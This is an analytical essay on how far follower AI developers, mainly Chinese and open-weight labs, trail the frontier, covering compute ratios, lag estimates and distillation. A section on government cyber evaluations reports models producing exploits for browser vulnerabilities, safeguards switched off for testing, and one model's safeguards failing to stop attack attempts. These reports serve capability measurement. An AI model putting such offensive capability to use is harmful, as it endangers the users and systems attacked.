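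A leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google built its chatbot, then called Bard, into its search engine and office software, which gave users a reason to stay even if a competitor offered an equally good model. Early profits can also pay for a scale of operation that later entrants cannot match.

In some contests, a small advantage wins the whole reward. A trading program slightly faster than its rivals can take the profit from a price difference before they react, and a better legal argument can win the case. A ceiling does little to help followers here, because the reward depends on being better than the opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest, even if the runner-up is nearly as good.

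The company that invests the most in compute does not always make an advance first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, which appeared in the same year. For specialized models like this, a company's total compute is a poor predictor of who will make the next advance.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

The formula that converts a ratio of raw compute into a time lag also works for effective compute. If the leader has *R* times as much as the follower, and both multiply theirs by *g* each year, the follower needs *T* years to reach the leader's present level, where *g*^*T* = *R*, so:

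*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If raw compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold lead puts the follower about 20 months behind. But better software helps the follower too, so the annual growth factor *g* should include it. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold, *g* is 50 and the lag falls to about seven months.

That is much closer to what researchers observe. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. If *g* is 50, a four-month lag implies that the leader has only 3.7 times the follower's effective compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's raw compute would have to make up the remaining factor of 2.7 by other means, such as distillation.

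The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress:

| Software progress a year | Growth in effective compute, *g* | Lag with a tenfold compute lead | Effective gap implied by a four-month lag | Factor the follower has made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 12 months | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 3× | 15 | 10 months | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 10× | 50 | 7 months | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 50× | 250 | 5 months | 6.3 | 1.6 |

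Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability. With 60-fold software progress a year, a tenfold compute lead is worth less than five months. But this method may be partly circular. If the model that used the least compute got there partly by training on a stronger model's outputs, the method counts that distillation as general software progress, which seems to leave less of the followers' catching up to explain separately.

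The four-month figure may also make followers look closer than they usually are. Over the same period, the average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, whose frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier must have been moving faster than usual. The index seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. If 14 points correspond to a 50-fold increase, 8 points correspond to about a ninefold gap in effective compute, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has made up almost none of its disadvantage.

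For many followers, however, the compute gap is larger than tenfold. The tenfold figure compares Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so each of them was further behind on its own. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American developers had between ten and a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. A hundredfold lead should be worth about 14 months when *g* is 50. A follower only 8 points behind despite such a gap would have made up a factor of about 11 in compute. So the evidence is compatible with followers making up very little or quite a lot, depending on how much compute they have.

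As with a gap in scores, faster growth shortens the lag without bringing the follower any closer. If effective compute grew a thousandfold a year, a tenfold lead would put the leader four months ahead. If training compute doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, and software progress stayed the same, the same lead would put the leader about nine months ahead instead of seven. Epoch AI thinks growth in compute could slow once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's chips, and a slowdown would give the leader more time.

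The lag also grows if the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, while software progress adds another factor of ten a year for both. A tenfold compute lead then becomes nearly sixteenfold in two years, but the lag increases only from about seven and a half months to nine. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, even a substantial change in that ratio moves the lag by only weeks or a few months.

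### Measures on which the gap closes

If the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's, the ratio between them grows without limit. Gundlach and colleagues show that the gap in capability does not have to grow without limit as well.

They compare a leader with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. They assume that each year chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms 2.8 times as efficient for both developers, while the leader also increases its investment 3.57-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. With the scaling law above, the gap in loss rises to about 0.2 after a little more than three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It shrinks because both models' losses approach the same minimum of 1.7, and the leader's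 gets close to it first. With an older version of the scaling law that has a flatter curve, the gap peaks at about ten years.

The meek developer's lag in months grows even as the gap in loss disappears. The developer needs until almost year six to reach the effective compute that the leader reaches in year three, and until year nineteen to reach what the leader has in year ten. At least as measured by loss, however, the additional compute brings less and less benefit.

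*Two AI Metrics Diverged* extends the argument to other measures of performance. It calls a metric meek if the gap between two developers eventually goes to zero even though their effective compute grows at different exponential rates, and mighty if it does not. Any metric that has an upper limit, changes smoothly, and never falls as compute rises is meek, because both developers approach the same limit.

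Metrics without a limit are nearly always mighty. If a metric's growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes exactly when the metric grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose the leader's effective compute is 14^*t* and the follower's is 4^*t*. Their natural logarithms are about 2.6*t* and 1.4*t*, and the difference keeps growing. Taking logarithms again turns the ratio of 2.6 to 1.4 into a constant difference of about 0.6, so the gap on a metric that follows log log *C* neither closes nor widens. But log log *C* grows so slowly that going from 10^25 operations to 10^50 would raise it by only 0.7. Any unbounded metric that keeps rising noticeably with compute will grow faster than that.

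One measure of a skill can have an upper limit while another measure of the same skill has no obvious one. In the paper's main example, two software engineers use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second engineer wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable chance of error. Task length has no obvious limit, so a better model is always worth having.

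The two views can be far apart. If a task consists of many independent steps and fails when any step goes wrong, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one of about 690 steps. Raising the success rate on each step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the task it can finish half the time ten times longer.

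In chess, most people came to care about a bounded measure, which is whether a computer can beat the best human. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so the gap between a phone and a supercomputer has closed on that measure, although beating the supercomputer still takes more than a phone.

A claim that the gap between American and Chinese AI is widening or narrowing matters for policy only if there is a reason to care about the measure behind it. Export controls could preserve a lasting gap in tasks where more capability is always useful. Where a fixed level is enough, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, they delay the follower. That delay can still be long. Even on a meek metric, where the gap eventually closes, it widens first, and the theorem doesn't establish whether closing takes three years or thirty.

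The evidence so far does not settle whether the gap closes. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range had been closing in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, but among models of a fixed size, the gap looked constant or was growing. They also doubt that their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, because such models do more than imitate a fixed body of human text.

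### xAI, Meta and what compute does not supply

If compute determined capability closely, the developers with the largest clusters would have the best models. xAI and Meta are the usual counterexamples.

Grok 4 was the largest known training run, but Epoch AI thinks it and its predecessor, Grok 3, were probably inefficient for their size. xAI's Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data center, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Even so, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in November 2026 that its upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk has little reason to understate how good xAI's models are, though he also predicted that Grok 5 could move ahead within months.

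xAI has not been far behind, however. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on one index of agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and carries out several steps by itself, according to a post by Musk that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) relays. xAI also had less compute than a list of its buildings suggests. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about two and a half times as much, and xAI has since rented out Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

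Differences of this size should not matter much. With *g* at 50, OpenAI's lead over xAI at the end of 2025 was worth about three months, and its lead over Anthropic, at most 1.7 to one, was worth at most about seven weeks. The timing of a release can easily matter more than that. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Anthropic's model led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Comparing leaders with followers, where the compute ratios are large, is a better test of whether compute matters than comparing the leaders with each other.

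At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but it had long used much of it for recommender systems. Late that year, Meta turned sharply toward frontier AI. Epoch AI recounts that it offered top researchers enormous pay packages, promised its new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute" and signed large contracts to rent more compute.

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, trained at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data center. Mark Zuckerberg called it a "much larger and more advanced class of models" and said it put Meta at the frontier (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Meta's published results show its models matching or beating the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, notes that independent tests had yet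 to confirm this. If they do, Meta's progress will support the link between compute and capability. Its chips did little for its position while it used them to rank posts and advertisements, and it would have caught up about a year after it began using them for frontier models. But Meta also hired researchers at the same time, so its success would not show how much the chips contributed.

Besides chips, a lab most obviously needs software that makes good use of them. Spreading a training run across a very large cluster is difficult, and bottlenecks can leave much of the hardware idle. Musk gave an engineering rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). xAI replaced the existing systems for running the model and for the trial-and-error stage of its training with its own code in C and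 C++.

xAI's team also revised the examples that it uses to fine-tune the model. Good data may matter more than new algorithms. Epoch AI thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress really comes from better data, including text that other models generate. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

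A developer also has to decide what to train, and having more chips doesn't settle that decision. OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5 and spent more on its later training, which produced a better model with less compute. More compute does help a developer choose well, because the developer can test more ideas, and at larger scale, before committing to one.

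## How far behind followers are

Published estimates of how far followers trail the frontier range from about five weeks to ten months. People disagree less about the models than this range suggests, because the estimates are based on different tests and different definitions of catching up, and some are for China while others are for open-weight models.

### Finding the date of a match

The date when the frontier first reached a follower's score is often ambiguous, because the frontier moves in steps and the score usually falls between two of them. Suppose the best closed model scored 45 in January, a new one scored 55 in April, and a follower's model scored 50 in July. The follower's lag is three months if measured from the April model and six months if measured from the January model. Assuming the frontier rose in a straight line between those two models gives a lag of four and a half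 months.

Raschka measures each lag from the release of the first closed model that matched or beat the follower, which gives the shortest of these lags. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and its Progress Index puts models from different years on a common scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

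### General capability

Epoch AI uses its own capability index. The difficulty of many tests and the ability of each AI model are estimated by fitting a statistical model to find the values that best predict the actual scores. An AI model can therefore have an index score without having taken every test.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that, since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the frontier (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). But DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until September 2024.

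For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took each day from January 1 to May 28, found the best open-weight model available, and measured how long ago the frontier had been at the same level. The average lag was four months. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

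Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with it under the strict rule, but may well have under the lenient one. The lenient rule also favors models with few test results, because their scores are more uncertain and it is harder to show that another model is better. The strict figure is also closer to the nearly seven months implied by the average gap in index scores.

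The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, averaging over score levels the first time and over days the second.

### Cyber skills and the Kimi K3 test

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models itself to measure how far followers lag in offensive cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro.

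The lag was longer on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than another Claude model seven months older. A long attack requires sustained planning as well as technical skill, so the models could have stalled because of a weakness in either. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

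Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint test of the model with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart in the US Commerce Department. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two evaluations.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets toward a working exploit for each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The top US models achieved it for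 an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 for none.

In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the safeguards on the US models, so those scores are higher than an ordinary customer could get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

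The joint test doesn't measure a lag, because it compares Kimi K3 with the best US models of the day and does not identify an earlier model at the same level. A gap of 44 percentage points is compatible with a lag of only four to seven months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the British institute had ever seen, so a follower four to seven months behind in July would have been level with the models from just before those jumps.

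Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar, later estimate. It reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 could still do a good deal of damage. In another test, it turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

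### Public and private tests

In the first half of 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. These figures come from about 110 comparisons on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the lag is the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 50% correct, and an open model passing it. Developers can more easily tune their models to a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, because anyone can read its questions.

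The difference suggests that developers of open-weight models tune more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason. But the estimate from private tests could also be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and that access might have raised the scores of closed models. Even so, four months probably understates the lag that customers would notice, because their work, like a private test, is usually new to the model.

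| Measure | Date | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI capability index | October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI capability index | May 2026 | Open-weight models in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | Open-weight models | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | Open-weight models | 8–10 months |
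| UK AISI cyber tests | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index, used by Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Progress Index, used by Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

### Five lags for one model

The choice of skills matters even for a single model. Soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated its lag from two indexes, each in two ways. One method counts from the US models with the nearest scores above and below Kimi K3's. The other fits trend lines to the Chinese and US frontiers and measures the time between them. With Raschka's figure, that makes five estimates:

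| How the lag was measured | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, first closed model to match it | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI capability index, nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI capability index, trend lines | 6.1 |

Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong in both. It beat every other model at designing web pages and matched the best at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips. But it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath. Open-weight models are also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI.

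The tests Moonshot chose also favored its model, Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported. Of those 35, 24 tested vision or agentic tasks and none tested cyber skills.

scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index for judging general capability, because it takes the difficulty of each test into account and depends less on weights that someone chose by hand. That seems right, although Kimi K3's score on it was provisional and based on few tests. A company that wants a coding agent might still learn more from the Intelligence Index.

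Most of these lag estimates also leave out cost, which can make followers look further behind than they are for a buyer on a budget. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. But scaling01 points out that Kimi K3 is a very large model and reasons less efficiently than its US rivals. The same chips could run fewer copies of it, so the lag would be longer if both sides were limited to equal hardware.

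### Release dates and unreleased models

Lags are measured between public releases, but developers have their models earlier. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and its employees had been using a model of that name since February 24, though perhaps not the same version. Such delays affect the lag only if they are longer for one developer than for the other. scaling01 thinks US developers wait longer because they do more safety testing, and suggests this could add about a month to China's true lag.

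scaling01 also thinks Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1, which scaling01 presumed had already finished training, came out about seven weeks after Moonshot's announcement. Followers can hold models back too, but the leaders' unreleased models matter more here, since they are the ones that could extend the frontier.

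### Catching up with today's best model

We can measure a follower's lag by looking back to when the frontier first reached the follower's current score. The follower will need the same amount of time to match the leader's best model today if both sides improve steadily at the same rate. If the leader has just made a large jump, catching up may take much longer.

scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, well above Kimi K3's provisional 155.5. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models put them at 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. Moonshot's own trend was steeper and reached that score in late December 2026, after about eight and a half months.

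Moonshot may have done slightly better than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, seven months after Mythos Preview. In Raschka's series, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at about the same level as Mythos Preview. The comparison is loose because the series uses an index on which Kimi K3 had also looked closer to the frontier.

### Why 2.7% is not a measure of time

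Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports the underlying scores on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, which were 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower score.

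Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and converts their votes into ratings like those used in chess. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A lead of 39 points implies that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change that prediction, but it would shrink the percentage gap between the two ratings from 2.7% to 1.6%.

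Converting the 39-point gap into time requires knowing how fast the top rating rises. At 10 points a month, the lag would be about four months, and at 20 points a month, about two. The votes also reflect which answers people like, and people may like both answers to an easy question.

The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier gaps were differences in benchmark scores, so comparing them with the 2.7% doesn't show how much the gap shrank. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. A falling percentage on a consistent scale is evidence that Chinese models are gaining, but none of these percentages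 measures how many months behind they are.

### China's lag and the lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI puts the average lag for Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, twice its 3.5-month average for open-weight models from 2023 to October 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from the early part of the period, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open models and Chinese models were further behind. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, counting only Chinese open models noticeably lengthens the open-model lag before July 2024 and hardly changes it afterward.

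The open-weight lag and China's lag could separate again. On Arena in March 2026, the best closed model led the best open model by 3.3% and the best Chinese model by 2.7%, so the top Chinese model was not open. In December, the leading American open-weight model was about three months behind its Chinese counterpart. If Chinese developers had kept their recent models closed, the open-weight lag would have been about six months instead of three, and China's lag would not have changed.

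### Whether the lags are growing

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. On both the public and the private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew after that. The best closed model's lead on Arena also rose, from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. But in cyber skills, UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend, and the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the shortest.

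China's lag has not clearly changed either. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were about three to six months behind, and DeepSeek's researchers gave the same range for their own models in October 2026. Government testers found that Chinese models were behind throughout this period. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the best Chinese model yet but still behind the leading US models. After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the US lead was holding and that export controls were working.

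Forecasts from past trends depend on which index is used. scaling01 found that if trends continued, Chinese models would overtake US models on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but would never catch up on Epoch AI's index. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Zhipu AI was gaining 16 and Moonshot 14. The Intelligence Index is capped at 100, and gaps tend to close on capped measures. The cap may not be the whole explanation, because the fastest gains by Moonshot and Zhipu AI were still larger than those of US developers after scaling01 adjusted for it.

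### The nine-month forecast

In late November 2026, news reports suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months. The full headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) linked the figure to both export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The forecast came from DeepSeek's researchers. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that they estimated internally in October that their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they completely lost access to distillation.

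The researchers made that estimate before the November rule on remote access, and it does not depend on the rule. The estimate was internal, so they had less reason to exaggerate than they would in public. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the extra three to six months would make distillation worth a roughly three- to sevenfold increase in effective compute. Chinese developers still have some access to American models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Even a nine-month lead would be shorter than the one to two years Anthropic hopes for.

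The forecasts that account for the November rule are about release schedules. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Safeguards against distillation had already slowed the model's development, and one source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters.

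Longer intervals between releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot's models are two months behind when they come out and the frontier keeps moving, a release every six months leaves Moonshot five months behind on average. One release a year leaves it eight months behind on average and 14 months behind just before the next release. China's lag would grow less if other Chinese developers released strong models in between, but many also rent chips abroad. Because the rule's grace period for existing data centers runs into February 2027, much of its effect may not show up in new models until later that year.

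## How followers make up for less compute

If software progresses at the best-guess rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about seven months, and one with a hundredth by about 14. Some Chinese developers are closer than these estimates imply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways they could be catching up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the output of the leader's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both get three times as much out of each operation, a leader with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

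### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek is the best-known inventor among the followers, and two of its methods show where the savings come from.

One way followers make up for less compute is by saving memory. When a language model writes, it keeps a record of all the earlier tokens (words or parts of words), and with long texts this record fills much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the record, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

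The other makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. The usual method trains a second network to predict the score, so that the developer can tell whether an answer was better or worse than expected. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's score *r_i* is compared with the group's average:

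*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If two of eight answers are right and a right answer scores 1, the right ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely.

A shortage of chips may encourage work like this. Epoch AI notes that a small developer has to look for savings and can also take a risk on an unusual design, because a failed run costs it less. Zhipu AI may have recently found a large saving. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. This is the company's own claim, but if it is right, GLM-5.4 is about a third or a quarter the size of models that perform as well.

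Inventing methods also takes compute. A method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so developers have to test it at several sizes. Anthropic doubts that chip shortages will make Chinese developers inventive enough to catch up, mainly because developers with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. This argument supports the tighter chip controls that Anthropic wants, but Epoch AI reaches much the same view. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI still finds roughly a twofold difference after adjusting for purchasing power.

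The record so far favors the leaders. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer all came from Google and OpenAI. Perhaps some of these ideas didn't need much compute to discover, but the companies that discovered them had a lot of it.

A follower's invention also helps the leader once the leader knows about it. DeepSeek published both MLA and GRPO, so any American developer can use them on far more hardware. A published method would narrow the gap only if it helped more at small scale than at large scale, and the Transformer helped more at large scale.

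### Copying the leader's methods

A follower that copies the leader doesn't have to try the ideas that failed. It can learn what the leader did from papers, from conversations between researchers, or by hiring the leader's staff. Just knowing that something is possible also helps, because it justifies putting more people and chips on the problem.

Google DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2 is a good test of whether followers can catch up, because outsiders at first knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the day DeepMind released the full details. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI estimates from a published graph that RoseTTAFold's average accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute.

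Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread even faster. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher but speculative.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested R1 and o1-preview for SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* R1 began about 12 points behind o1-preview on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. An updated version of R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview was released.

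DeepSeek could move quickly because it built R1 by further training V3, a model it had finished in December 2024. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a leader makes an advance, then loses its lead as others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model fell by about half with each new era. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But three eras make a short trend, and GLM-5.2 needed six months to pass GPT-5.2. The measure also leaves out closed models released later in each era. By the time DeepSeek matched o1-preview, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

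Even perfect copying takes time if the method requires training a new model. A follower that understood everything about the leader's model on the day it came out would still have to train its own, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. If the leader's effective compute grows 50-fold a year, it grows about 2.7-fold in those three months. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so the copy would be out of date by the time it was finished.

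Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could learn this by copying.

Leaders also copy. They read the academic literature, study open models and hire from universities and smaller companies. One estimate from the economics of innovation is that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other companies working on similar technology spend 10% more on research. Market value is a poor proxy for model quality, but Epoch AI reasonably doubts that an effect this size could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

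### Training on the leader's outputs

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to a set of tasks, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar text. In the strict sense, the term means training a model on the probabilities that the strong model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone, but outsiders usually see only the text. A leader that distills its own models can use both the text and the probabilities.

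AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical small project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can keep using it.

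DeepSeek's experiment with R1 shows more clearly how much distillation can do. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, largely written by R1. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, with AIME the harder, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
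| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

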